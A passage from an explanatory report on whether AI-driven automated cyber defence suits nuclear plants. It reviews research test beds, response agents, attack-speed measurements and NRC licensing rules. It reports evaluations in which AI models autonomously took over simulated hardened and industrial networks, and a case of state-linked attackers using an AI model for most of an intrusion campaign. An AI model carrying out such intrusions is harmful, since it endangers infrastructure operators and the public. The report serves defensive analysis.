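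*iFANnpp* (2024) describes another experiment on the same simulator, from earlier work by You and colleagues. It tested software that automatically corrects for the effects of falsified data. This correction is an automated cyber response even though it doesn't disconnect anything. After a false alarm, such software could replace a correct reading with a worse estimate, which might cause a controller to move a valve.

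A more recent test bed connects the simulator to a physical controller and a digital twin, a virtual copy of the plant that updates as the plant changes. In *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026), researchers changed a cooling-water temperature from about 15°C to 200°C and watched the false value reach the twin. The demonstration helps check the test bed, but a simple limit on plausible temperatures would have caught the change.

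PUR-1 also has a digital twin. Theos, Lau and colleagues (2026) report in *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* that it follows the reactor in real time, makes short-term forecasts and can send recommended actions back over a two-way link. They tested its accuracy and speed, and describe the results as groundwork for evaluating uses such as cybersecurity and autonomous control. At a power plant, a one-way gateway would stop the twin from sending those recommendations back.

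### Software that acts

Most software that acts on its own is trained with reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in a simulation and gains or loses points for the results. *Autonomous Attack Mitigation for Industrial Control Systems* (2021) describes an early agent that could investigate and clean up computers on a simulated industrial network. The agents in *Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025) could also isolate parts of a network, install patches and restart machines across eight simulated subsystems. According to *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025), the stated goal of defence-funded research in this field is fully autonomous cyber defence.

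In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) of Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology tested an agent on an emulated industrial network that controls two water tanks. The agent could reset individual computers, the control process for either tank, or everything at once. It couldn't observe the attacker directly, so it estimated the attacker's progress from counts of network packets. Against three kinds of attacker, it did almost as well as an ideal agent with complete information.

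The agent was trained with a score that deducts 10 points for each step a tank process is corrupted, 3 for resetting that process and 12 for resetting everything. Resetting the process therefore improves the expected score within one step if the chance of corruption is above 30 per cent. The deduction for a reset is the same whatever the tank is doing, but at a nuclear plant, restarting a water-supply controller might be harmless during refuelling and serious just after a trip. Le and Stadler acknowledge that their work does not yet consider operational safety, and plan to include safety constraints in tests on an industrial test bed.

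Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) included the disruption caused by defensive actions in their scoring in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They report that, on a virtual computer network with simulated users, the learning agents did better overall than an agent with hand-written rules and came closest to the performance of human operators, which suggests that the humans still did better.

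The best measurement of harm to a physical process comes from a simulated water treatment plant. In *BALLAST*, Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) tested a defence that keeps changing network addresses so that an attacker can't map the network reliably. Before each change, a model forecasts water levels and acidity for the next ten seconds, and the software cancels the change if either might leave its safe range. The software also keeps the old addresses working briefly so that messages already sent can arrive.

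The team ran each defence 50 times, for half an hour each time. They counted a safety violation whenever a water level or the acidity stayed outside its limits for two consecutive one-second readings.

| Defence | Safety violations in 50 runs | Network packets lost | Attacker's probes that found a device |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 99.5% |
| Address change every minute, with no checks | 16 | 12.3% | 35.2% |
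| Earlier learning agent | 5 | 5.9% | 12.4% |
| BALLAST | 0 | 0.08% | 14.8% |

The unchecked defence caused physical harm even without an attacker. Checking the plant before each address change removed the observed violations but slightly reduced security, since each cancelled change leaves the attacker's map valid for longer. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues point out that address changes do not stop an attacker who already has a device's real address.

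Fifty runs without a violation still allow a true rate of up to 5.8 per cent per run, which could mean nearly three violations a day at 48 half-hour runs. A ten-second forecast would also be far too short for many nuclear decisions, because a response that interferes with cooling might not cause visible trouble until much later. The useful ideas for a nuclear plant are the check itself and the rule that the software leaves the network as it is when the forecast is doubtful.

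### What the tests leave unmeasured

The table compares the five studies with the most detailed results.

| Study | Role of the software | Can it tell an attack from a fault? | Where did the team test it? | Did they measure harm from a wrong response? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smidts and colleagues | Detects and advises | Yes, in a small test | Hardware rig and plant simulator | No, they assumed values |
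| Dahm and colleagues | Detects | Not with unfamiliar attacks | Altered recordings from a research reactor, plus real network traffic | No |
| Vasili and colleagues | Detects | Not tested in depth | Altered recordings from a research reactor | No |
| Le and Stadler | Acts | Not tested | Emulated water tanks | No, they assumed fixed costs |
| Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues | Acts | Not tested, since it changes addresses without waiting for an alarm | Simulated water plant | Yes |

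None of these teams tested a tool on an operating power reactor. A plant could first run a tool without letting it act and record what it would have blocked. Engineers could then work out how each block would have affected the plant. The trial would need to include maintenance, refuelling and, if possible, a reactor trip.

Such a test would also need to be long. If mistakes happen at random, it would take about three years with no harmful ones to show with 95 per cent confidence that a tool makes fewer than one harmful mistake a year. Three similar plants could show this in one year if they all used the same version of the software throughout.

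## Are people too slow to respond to AI-assisted attacks?

People are often too slow to stop an attack on an office network. An intruder can move from one computer to the next before anyone reads the alarm, so if a person must approve every response, none may come in time. At a nuclear plant, people can be too slow to stop an intruder and still have time to keep the core cool, because the reactor shuts down automatically and the fuel takes time to overheat. They have less margin if the attack also defeats the protection system, or if the reactor is controlled over a network.

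### The argument in 2020

Booker and Musman were early to argue that some responses must be automatic, because attacks can move faster than people can decide and AI would make them faster still. They also thought the best response might be too complicated for someone in a hurry to work out. Even for simplified networks, some of the best strategies they found were decision graphs with more than 100,000 nodes.

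Their method treats defence as a partially observable Markov decision problem, a series of choices by a defender who cannot see the true state of the network. The defender holds a belief $b(s)$, which is the probability of each possible state $s$, such as "only the first computer is compromised". After an action $a$ and a sensor reading $z$, the belief becomes

$$b'(s') \propto O(s',a,z)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

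Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the network moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ after action $a$, and $O(s',a,z)$ is the probability of reading $z$ in the new state. The sign $\propto$ means the results are scaled to add up to 1. The software simulates possible futures from this belief and picks the action with the best average score.

An example with partly invented numbers shows how the attacker's speed matters. A computer has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised. Its sensor detects 90 per cent of compromises but gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. One alarm raises the probability of compromise to 8.3 per cent, and a second raises it to 45 per cent. Booker and Musman's scoring deducts 30 points for resetting the computer and 800 for losing a target.

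If the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of moving before the next reading, the expected loss from an attack while waiting for that reading is $0.083 \times 0.1 \times 800$, or about 7 points. A second alarm might then make a reset necessary, which adds 5 points to the expected loss. The total for waiting is therefore about 12 points, compared with 30 for an immediate reset. If the attacker is certain to move, the expected loss from an attack rises to 67 points and the defender should reset at once.

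This is a sound argument for acting quickly when the action carries a small penalty. If the penalty for a reset were 100 points, a single alarm would not justify it even against the fast attacker. Booker and Musman also assumed the speed of attacks in their 2020 paper rather than measuring it. They still saw a role for people, suggesting that automated responses could "buy time" while analysts assess the situation.

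### How fast are attacks now?

CrowdStrike found that criminals took an average of 48 minutes in 2024 and 29 minutes in 2025 to get from the first computer they compromised to a second. The fastest took less than a minute. Attacks can also be fast without AI. The Slammer worm, which reached Davis-Besse in 2003, at first doubled its number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds. But Slammer had only one way of spreading, whereas an AI agent can try something else when a defence stops it.

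The best recent measurement of this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, while an older model failed every time. In April, AISI had reported that a model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time.

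The faster model, GPT-6.2 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). It succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). That record is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent.

Fifteen hours is long enough for a person to respond if somebody is watching the network. This network had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, so nobody was watching. A setup error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse. The result is strong evidence that AI can break into a well-defended network cheaply and without help, but it is no evidence that human defenders would have been too slow.

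Tests on industrial equipment have produced much shorter times. The contractor Booz Allen ran AI models through eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory, and they met every objective. In one case they got from the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). The defences in each test may explain much of the difference from AISI's 15 hours, but the models and objectives also differed.

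The security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan complete attacks, but not to carry them out. Three models succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of attempts, as Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. The strongest foreign model with downloadable weights succeeded in 36.2 per cent. Frenos sells security products, and outsiders cannot easily check its results because it did not name the models. Sabin adds that even a failed attack can disrupt industrial equipment, which may be sensitive to unexpected traffic.

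### What attackers are actually doing

Real attackers have started to hand much of their work to AI. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and broken into a small number of them. The company estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

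In August 2026, US agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated programs to study industrial controllers exposed to the internet and develop attacks on them. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) quotes the agencies as calling this "an active threat". The campaign is more relevant to a power plant than an attack on a bank would be, but a nuclear plant's protected controllers should not be reachable from the internet.

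When Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) launched its annual review on 3 November 2026, its chief executive warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. But the NCSC also said experts had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of software flaws being found, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

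Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements could be true if attackers were using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. The later statement is more direct evidence, though the NCSC gave no count. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency added that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that good ordinary security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It also said the attackers' tools were noisy and easy to detect, but future tools may be quieter.

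The review also calls it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. *AI-powered malware ‘highly likely’ to be used to hack UK infrastructure* (Milmo, 2026) explains that critical infrastructure includes energy, food, health, finance and other sectors. An attack on a hospital's office computers would fulfil the forecast, so the forecast is weak evidence about the risk to reactors.

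### Faster exploitation and slow patching

Another common measure of speed is the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers. Google's security firm Mandiant put the average at 32 days for 2021 and 2022, and at five days for 2023. The NCSC has warned that AI could shorten this time from days to hours, according to City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure*. AI also increases the number of flaws found. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to Martin's article on the annual review.

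These times show how soon an organisation needs to patch, not how fast an intruder moves once inside. A plant that patches some equipment only when it refuels may leave a flaw open for 18 months, or about 550 days. If attackers can use the flaw after five hours instead of five days, the exposed period grows by less than 1 per cent. Such a plant never relied on quick patching, but keeping attackers away from the equipment becomes more important as more flaws become known.

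### Three clocks

Whether people are too slow depends on how long the intrusion takes to spread, how long the plant then takes to reach a dangerous state, and how long a person needs to decide. Let $H$ be the time from the start of the intrusion until serious harm, which is the first two times added together. Let $D$ be the time until someone or something detects the intrusion, $P$ the further time a person needs to decide and act, and $S$ the further time software needs. Automation changes the outcome only if

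$$D + S < H < D + P$$

A person is fast enough if $H$ is longer than $D+P$. If $H$ is shorter than $D+S$, even the software is too slow, and only earlier detection or a better barrier would help.

In a hypothetical case, an intruder compromises an office laptop at 2 a.m. Monitoring software detects this after 5 minutes and could isolate the laptop a minute later. The analyst on call needs 45 minutes to wake up, log in, read the alarm and decide. If the intruder takes 29 minutes, CrowdStrike's average, to reach a file server, the software could isolate the laptop in time, at 6 minutes, but the analyst would be too late, at 50. During the day, an analyst who needed only 15 minutes would also be in time. If the intruder moved on within a minute, both the software and the analyst would be too late.

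Cheap attacks can also overwhelm people by their number. If an analyst needs ten minutes per alarm and nine alarms arrive every hour, three go unread each hour. After an eight-hour shift, 24 are waiting, and the last will wait another four hours. Hiring a second analyst would solve this problem, but an attacker who pays $168 per attempt can launch more attacks for less money than a company needs to hire more analysts.

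A contractor could also connect an infected maintenance computer to a plant network behind a one-way gateway while the reactor is at full power. The malicious program would need 16 minutes, Booz Allen's figure, to reach the controller for the steam generators' water supply and stop the flow. With the same detection and decision times as in the office example, software could block the computer after 6 minutes, but a person would act after 50, too late to protect the controller.

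The reactor then trips automatically because the water level is low, and the emergency water supply starts. If both work, the core stays cool and the security team does not need to rush. Suppose the attack has also disabled the emergency supply, and the steam generators hold 100 tonnes of water. Boiling it all away at their high pressure takes about 150 billion joules. A 3,000 MW (thermal) reactor that has run for a year gives off that much heat in about an hour after the trip, according to the decay heat formula.

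Even then the core would not be damaged immediately, because the water in the reactor's own circuit would first have to heat up and boil off. The operators would have at least an hour to restore a water supply, perhaps by starting a pump by hand, and they could do this without knowing that the cause was a cyberattack. Some plants have less time. The steam generators at Three Mile Island held far less water and boiled dry within minutes, although serious core damage began only about two hours into the accident.

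| | Office laptop at 2 a.m. | Protected plant network at full power |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion reaches its target | 29 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Serious harm follows | At once | More than an hour later, if the reactor trips but its steam generators get no water |
| Software could block it after | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| A person could block it after | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| What the faster block saves | The company's files | The controller, and probably a reactor trip |

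The plant example favours people because the reactor trips. If the water stopped at full power and the reactor did not trip, pressure in the reactor circuit could become dangerous within a couple of minutes. No one on the security team could act that fast, and software that detected the attack only then would not help either. But software that had blocked the maintenance computer in the sixth minute would have prevented the sequence. This scenario is the strongest argument for automation on a protected network. It arises only if the attack defeats the main protection system and any diverse backup as well as the controller.

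### Can protection work without the cyber team?

The usual reply to the argument that people are too slow is that hardwired protection works without anyone having to diagnose an attack. Safety analyses already allow for operators doing nothing in the first 30 minutes.

This reply is stronger at older plants with analogue protection than at plants with digital protection, which an attacker may be able to alter, as the intruders at the Saudi petrochemical plant tried to do. It also applies only to the start of an emergency. Operators must then manage the cooling, and their displays may be falsified. Automated blocking would not help if the false readings were already on the screen, but an independent gauge might.

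People can also approve actions in advance, which removes most of the delay without removing the human decision. If a shift manager has already agreed that software may disconnect any unrecognised maintenance computer, then $P$ shrinks to nearly $S$. But somebody has to foresee the situation. An AI agent that changes its approach when blocked may soon find one that nobody foresaw, and an insider may know which actions the software is allowed to take.

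### What isolation leaves open

A one-way gateway removes much of what made the AI agents in these tests effective. AISI's report describes them forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools, which all require seeing results and sending new commands. An attacker facing a gateway would have to plan everything beforehand and get someone to carry the program in. Frenos's results suggest that some models are good at planning, but a plan based on an out-of-date drawing can fail, and the attacker would have no chance to correct it.

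Portable media are the best-known way around the gateway, as Stuxnet showed. Once inside, malware can spread as fast as the network can carry it. Scanning every device before connecting it helps against known malware, and people have time to do this because a contractor can wait ten minutes for the scan.

Attacks through suppliers are harder to guard against. If an update was altered at the factory, staff would install it themselves, perhaps on several redundant channels, and a security tool might have no spread to interrupt. Insiders pose a similar problem because they already have access, and $H$ may be only the time it takes to enter a command. A tool might detect an unusual command, but blocking it would mean overruling an authorised person who might be dealing with a real emergency. Requiring a second person to approve critical changes would slow an insider down without the risk of a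 tool blocking an emergency response.

### Reactors that people operate from a distance

Some new reactors may lack the benefit of isolation. In September 2026, Patel (2026) reported in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that engineers had adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, for the first time in the United States. Purdue's research reactor produces so little heat that the test provides almost no evidence about cooling. But some developers of very small power reactors hope to run several sites from one control centre.

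Remote operation needs a path for commands to enter the plant, which a one-way gateway prevents. The argument that people respond too slowly is therefore stronger for remotely operated reactors, because an AI agent that took over the control centre could send commands and watch the results. One compromised centre could also affect every reactor it operates.

Cutting the connection is the obvious automated response, but it would leave the licensed operators unable to exercise their authority over the reactor. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the reactor does after it loses contact. An hour after shutdown, a reactor that produces 10 MW of heat gives off only about 110 kilowatts, by the same formula as before, and it may be possible to design it so that this heat is removed without pumps or people. If such a reactor shuts down and cools itself whenever it loses contact, software could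 cut the link on fairly weak evidence of an attack, though the plant would lose output. If the reactor needs outside instructions to stay safe, both cutting the link and leaving it open are dangerous, and the design is poorly suited to remote operation.

Equipment at the reactor could also reject any remote command that exceeds fixed limits, while always accepting a shutdown command. An attacker could then shut down the reactor but not push it outside those limits.

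### Attacks that wait

State attackers may have no need to hurry. The NCSC's chief executive said in a June 2026 lecture that adversaries were already "prepositioning" themselves in the technology that infrastructure depends on, according to ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks*. The agency had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in a year, and believed about three-quarters had links to states. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* also reports the NCSC's forecast that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale.

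In a dormant attack, the intruder may spend months getting into position, which gives people plenty of time to respond if anything alerts them. When the attack starts, the malware may already be on every machine it needs, so blocking its spread would achieve nothing. Fast response software would help only if it detected the intrusion during those months, when speed would hardly matter.

NCSC officials disagree somewhat about whether AI favours the attacker. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders cannot use AI as freely, because an attacker loses little when an attempt fails, while a defender's mistake disrupts a live system. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his view that a human has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, and that automated defence is not yet reliable enough.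 According to the more optimistic November review, defenders will keep a "structural advantage" because they own the environment and can decide what behaviour is acceptable in it. The agency is putting £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents meant to detect and block attacks at "machine speed".

A nuclear plant should have more of this advantage than most organisations, since its equipment changes rarely and engineers document what each device should do. Staff could compare a controller's software with an approved copy whenever the plant refuels. This is extremely slow by the standards of Cyber Shield, but it could reveal a dormant alteration before an attacker used it. The reactor would already be shut down, and staff would have days to decide what to do.

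## What do US rules require before a new security tool is installed?

Before a US nuclear plant installs a new security tool, it must assess how the tool could affect its safety, security and emergency equipment, but it does not always need the NRC's permission. No US rule specifically forbids software from disconnecting a device automatically, and none requires it, so much depends on which devices the tool can reach.

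Suppose a licensee wants to buy a network monitor for an operating plant. The monitor reads copies of the messages on the plant's control network and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. It can also make a network switch cut off a device, and the licensee can turn this feature on or off for each device.

### What the main rule protects

The main cybersecurity rule is section 73.54 of the NRC's regulations, which dates from 2009. Its text in the eCFR, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires "high assurance" that a plant's digital systems are adequately protected against cyberattacks up to the design basis threat. That threat is the NRC's description of the attackers a plant must be able to defend against. The rule covers systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness, including communications with outside officials. It also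 covers support systems whose compromise would harm any of those functions.

In 2010 the NRC's commissioners decided that the rule also covers the balance of plant (the turbine, the generator and other equipment outside the reactor systems) where that equipment matters to radiological safety. The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), a draft revision of its main cybersecurity guide, explains that licensees changed their plans to match. In 2014 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents plant owners, petitioned the NRC to reduce the set of protected systems, and the NRC refused in 2021.

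Licensees must protect these systems from attacks that damage data or software, expose confidential data, deny access to systems, or disturb their operation. Denial of access matters most for the monitor, because an intruder could trick it into isolating a healthy controller. Unlike isolation caused by an accidental false alarm, this would be a cyberattack that the licensee must protect against, so the licensee can't dismiss it as a defect for the vendor to fix.

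The rule also requires defence in depth, which means several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces another. The plant must be able to "detect, respond to, and recover from cyber attacks". Its cybersecurity plan must describe how staff will detect and respond to an attack in time, limit the consequences, fix the weakness the attacker exploited and restore the affected equipment. The monitor would help with detection and perhaps with limiting the consequences. It can't restore a controller's software, so the plant still needs clean backups, spare parts and people who know how to use them. The plant would also need a new procedure for reconnecting a device the monitor had cut off.

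Some requirements are not public, so a vendor cannot learn everything a licensee must satisfy from the published rules alone. The NRC issued security orders in 2002 and 2003 that include cyber provisions, and it withholds the details because they could help an attacker.

### The monitor is also a target

Engineers can connect a monitor so that it receives copies of the plant's messages but cannot send anything back. An attacker who took over such a monitor could hide or invent alarms, but the plant's devices would keep communicating. With the isolation feature turned on, the attacker could disconnect every device the monitor is allowed to isolate. The monitor would then be a support system whose compromise could harm a protected function, which makes it a critical digital asset.

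The rule might well cover a tool that only monitors too, since the plant's security plan would rely on it. The NRC has resisted excluding such equipment. NEI wrote guidance in 2012 on which assets the rule covers, and the NRC accepted it with two exceptions. The NRC objected that the guidance wrongly excluded computers used in plants' security programmes, and that people could read some of its wording as excluding equipment for testing and maintaining safety systems.

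A tool classified as a critical digital asset is subject to a long list of controls. Plants had identified so many of these assets that NEI published a method in 2017 for applying the controls more efficiently. A licensee could reduce the work by limiting what the monitor can do. If the monitor can isolate only two maintenance computers, an attacker who takes it over can use it to disconnect only those two.

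### Where the monitor can sit

The NRC must approve each plant's cybersecurity plan. Of the 55 plants operating in January 2026, 54 had based their plans on NEI 08-09, the industry's template, and one had used the NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). Each document lists 147 security controls. Regulatory guides are not binding, and a licensee may use another method if it can justify the choice. The current revision of the guide dates from 3 February 2023, according to Gavrilas's *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1*.

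Both documents sort a plant's networks into security levels, numbered in the opposite order from the IAEA's layers. Level 4 is the most protected and contains the safety systems, while level 0 is the outside world. In the guide's model arrangement, data may flow from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, but not back. Individual plants draw the boundaries somewhat differently and usually enforce them with one-way gateways.

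These levels rule out some products before any software review. Many commercial monitors rely on the maker's cloud service to decide what is suspicious and send back an instruction, which a one-way gateway would block.

The levels also affect who can undo a mistake. An analyst in the business office could see that the monitor had isolated a controller but could not send a command to reconnect it. Somebody inside the protected network would have to reconnect it, perhaps by walking to a cabinet. If the plan assumes that a person can reverse an isolation within five minutes, every shift needs a qualified person close enough to the cabinet to do so.

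### Evaluating the monitor before installation

Section 73.54 requires a licensee to evaluate modifications to protected assets before making them. The evaluation must show that the plant will still meet the rule's goal of protecting its safety, security and emergency functions. The guide and the template divide this work into impact analysis, testing, configuration control and checks on suppliers.

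An impact analysis identifies the new connections, software and accounts that the monitor adds, and what could happen if any of them failed. The analysis is much harder if the monitor can also isolate devices. If it could isolate any of 200 devices, and the effect of losing each one depended on whether the plant was at full power, starting up, refuelling or recovering from a reactor trip, there would be 800 cases to study. If it could also isolate two devices at once, the 19,900 possible pairs, each in four plant states, would add 79,600 cases.

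Suppose the licensee allows the tool to isolate only ten devices, one at a time. That leaves only 40 cases, which engineers could work through in a few weeks. Something outside the detection software, such as a simple circuit in the switch, needs to enforce the limit of one device at a time. Otherwise, a fault that causes a mistaken isolation might also remove the limit.

The licensee would test the monitor on spare equipment that resembles the plant's network. Besides checking that it detects attacks, the tests should cover what happens when it loses power, fills its storage or receives a defective update, since the CrowdStrike outage began with an update file that had passed the company's checks.

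Configuration control means keeping a record of the approved settings and evaluating each later change. This is awkward for a product that needs frequent updates to detect new threats, because an update that changes what counts as suspicious also changes when the product isolates devices. If the maker issued an update every day and each evaluation took eight hours, the licensee would spend 2,920 hours a year on evaluations, more than one full-time job. Four updates a year would take 32 hours, so the licensee would probably choose the slower schedule. The licensee must also keep the supporting records until the NRC terminates the plant's licence, or for at least three years if newer ones replace them.

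Supply-chain controls cover how far the licensee can trust the maker, how the maker tested the product and whether anyone could have tampered with it on the way to the plant. These checks deserve extra care for a monitor because a compromised one might reach every device it connects to, rather than endangering a single pump as a compromised pump controller would.

### When a security control would do harm

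Regulatory Guide 5.71 and NEI 08-09 both advise licensees not to apply a security control that would harm a protected function. The licensee should instead address the same threat another way and document why the alternative is adequate. For example, it could turn off isolation for the controllers that regulate the water supply to the steam generators, and instead lock their cabinets, restrict who may connect equipment to them and regularly compare their software with an approved copy. If the plan relied on isolation, turning it off without substituting other measures would not be acceptable.

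Much depends on how the NRC defines "adverse impact." The definition includes the loss or impairment of a function, reduced reliability, and a reduced ability to call for outside help. A footnote to the NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) makes an exception. If someone compromises a support system and a safety system responds by actuating properly or failing safe, the NRC does not consider this an adverse impact, as long as no radiological sabotage results. An attack that caused only a spurious trip might therefore not count as an adverse impact.

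The exception applies only when the safety system works as designed. A vendor could argue by analogy, with some justification, that its monitor does no harm if the worst result of a mistake is a trip. But a protection system that loses one channel and keeps running has become less reliable, which the definition counts as an adverse impact. If the isolation trips the reactor and also blanks a display, the operators lose a function they need, even if the trip itself goes well.

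### Do the rules allow automatic isolation?

Section 73.54 requires a plan to describe how the licensee will maintain "the capability for timely detection and response to cyber attacks". It doesn't define "timely" or mention automation. Regulatory Guide 5.71 and NEI 08-09 call for licensees to monitor their systems and respond to attacks, but neither document forbids or requires letting software isolate a device without a new human decision.

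The NRC built its controls by adapting the "high impact" set in NIST's security catalogue. The current version of that set includes an automatic response to unauthorised software changes, in which the system shuts down, restarts or applies another control chosen in advance. The catalogue also offers automatic response to suspicious events as an optional addition, and NIST recommends the least disruptive action that will end the event.

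NIST's distinction makes sense for a power plant, because engineers can check a comparison with an approved copy more easily than a judgement that something is suspicious. But shutting down or restarting a controller could be dangerous even if someone really had altered it, so engineers would need to adapt the NIST control carefully before using it on a cooling system.

The rules leave open whether a tool may isolate equipment automatically, so the licensee has to settle this in its own evaluation. A licensee could justify automatic isolation of a maintenance computer by citing the need for a timely response. For a pump controller, the ban on harming protected functions would probably outweigh that need.

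### When the monitor also needs a safety review

Installing the monitor changes the plant, so the licensee must check it against section 50.59 of the NRC's regulations as well as evaluate its cybersecurity. Section 50.59 lets a licensee make a change without first asking the NRC if the change requires no new technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. One criterion is that the change causes a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction. Another is that it creates the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from any in the plant's safety analysis. If a change meets any of the criteria, the licensee needs a licence amendment.

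Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed generally treats a likelihood that less than doubles as a minimal increase. In the earlier example of four protection channels, the trip fails about 3.97 times in a million with all four in service and about 298 times with one isolated. If the channel is isolated for a fraction $f$ of the year, the average chance of failure doubles when

$$3.97(1-f) + 298f = 2 \times 3.97$$

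This gives $f \approx 0.0135$, or about 118 hours a year. Occasional short isolations of one channel would stay well below that.

If one software error could isolate all four channels without tripping the reactor, however, the trip would be certain to fail for as long as the isolation lasted, and only about two minutes of isolation a year would double the average chance of failure. Such an error could also be a malfunction that the safety analysis does not cover, which would require an amendment however unlikely the error was. The channel figures are invented, and a real reactor can trip on several different measurements. Still, the licensee should worry much more about whether the monitor can isolate several channels together than about how often it isolates one.

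IEEE 603, the standard for safety systems, supports the same conclusion. It requires redundant channels to be independent of each other and of non-safety equipment. A single monitor that could disconnect all four channels would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

Regulatory Guide 1.152 applies when a digital safety system includes security features. Its 2011 revision covers protecting the system from unwanted code during development and building security features in properly. A licensee that wanted to make isolation part of the protection system itself would describe the feature in its application for a licence amendment. The NRC would review the feature only together with the safety functions, to check that it did not make the system less reliable. The vendor therefore couldn't present the amendment as proof that the NRC had found the monitor effective at stopping attacks.

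Section 73.58 joins the safety and security reviews by requiring a licensee to assess and manage possible harm to safety or security before it changes the plant's configuration or its security. If the licensee finds a conflict between the two, it must tell the right people and take steps to maintain both. The section covers planned and unplanned activities, including system reconfiguration.

An automatic isolation is arguably an unplanned reconfiguration, and it happens too quickly for anyone to assess it first. The licensee could therefore meet the duty only by assessing each permitted isolation in advance. That is feasible for the 40 cases in the short list but hardly feasible for the 80,400 single and paired isolations in the long one.

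The table applies these rules to three versions of the monitor. The entries are judgements, and the facts of a particular plant could change them.

| Question | Watches only | Can isolate two maintenance computers | Can isolate protection channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a critical digital asset? | Probably | Yes, if losing either computer could affect a protected function | Yes |
| What is hardest to show? | That copying messages does not slow the network | That no plant readings or urgent repairs depend on the computers | That one error cannot disable several channels |
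| What would the safety review probably find? | No effect on the safety analysis | Little or no effect, if the computers have no other job | A need for a licence amendment |
| Would the NRC have to approve it first? | Probably not | Probably not | Almost certainly |

The licensee may also have to update its cybersecurity plan. It can do this without prior approval if the change doesn't make the plan less effective. Adding a monitor would normally meet that condition, but replacing an existing protection with one might not.

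### What inspectors would check

If the monitor needs no license amendment, the NRC may first examine it at a routine inspection after installation. Licensees do not have to submit their detailed procedures and analyses for approval, though inspectors can ask for them.

The NRC inspected each plant's cybersecurity every two years from 2022 to 2025 and moved to every three years in 2026. If a tool is installed at a random time, the next inspection would now come 18 months later on average, up from 12. The on-site work takes about 70 hours, shared between two inspectors with help from a contractor. At a plant with 1,000 digital assets, that would allow about four minutes per asset, so inspectors look at a sample and might not choose the monitor.

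The Inspector General counted 339 deficiencies found in inspections between January 2022 and September 2025, or about three per inspection. They involved 73 of the 147 controls. Some licensees blamed unclear guidance and said that inspectors judged the same control differently. The auditors saw such a disagreement when they observed an inspection. They traced the problem to the guidance, which gives little detail on how far a licensee must go with each control. Licensees learned what the NRC expected mostly through unrecorded conversations.

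The audit still called the inspection programme fundamentally robust. But unclear guidance is a bigger problem when a tool is unfamiliar. Inspectors told the auditors that most plants had not changed their cybersecurity programmes significantly since 2021, so few inspectors are likely to have seen a monitor that isolates devices at a nuclear plant. Eight of the NRC's 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors had less than a year's experience. A licensee would be wise to discuss the monitor with the NRC before buying it and to keep a written record of the answers.

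The audit recommended new guidance on how to apply and judge the controls. Meanwhile, the NRC's commissioners approved a plan in April 2026 to carry out security inspections with about half the resources, according to the agency's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*. Licensees will have to do more of the work of catching badly designed tools.

### A rule that starts from consequences

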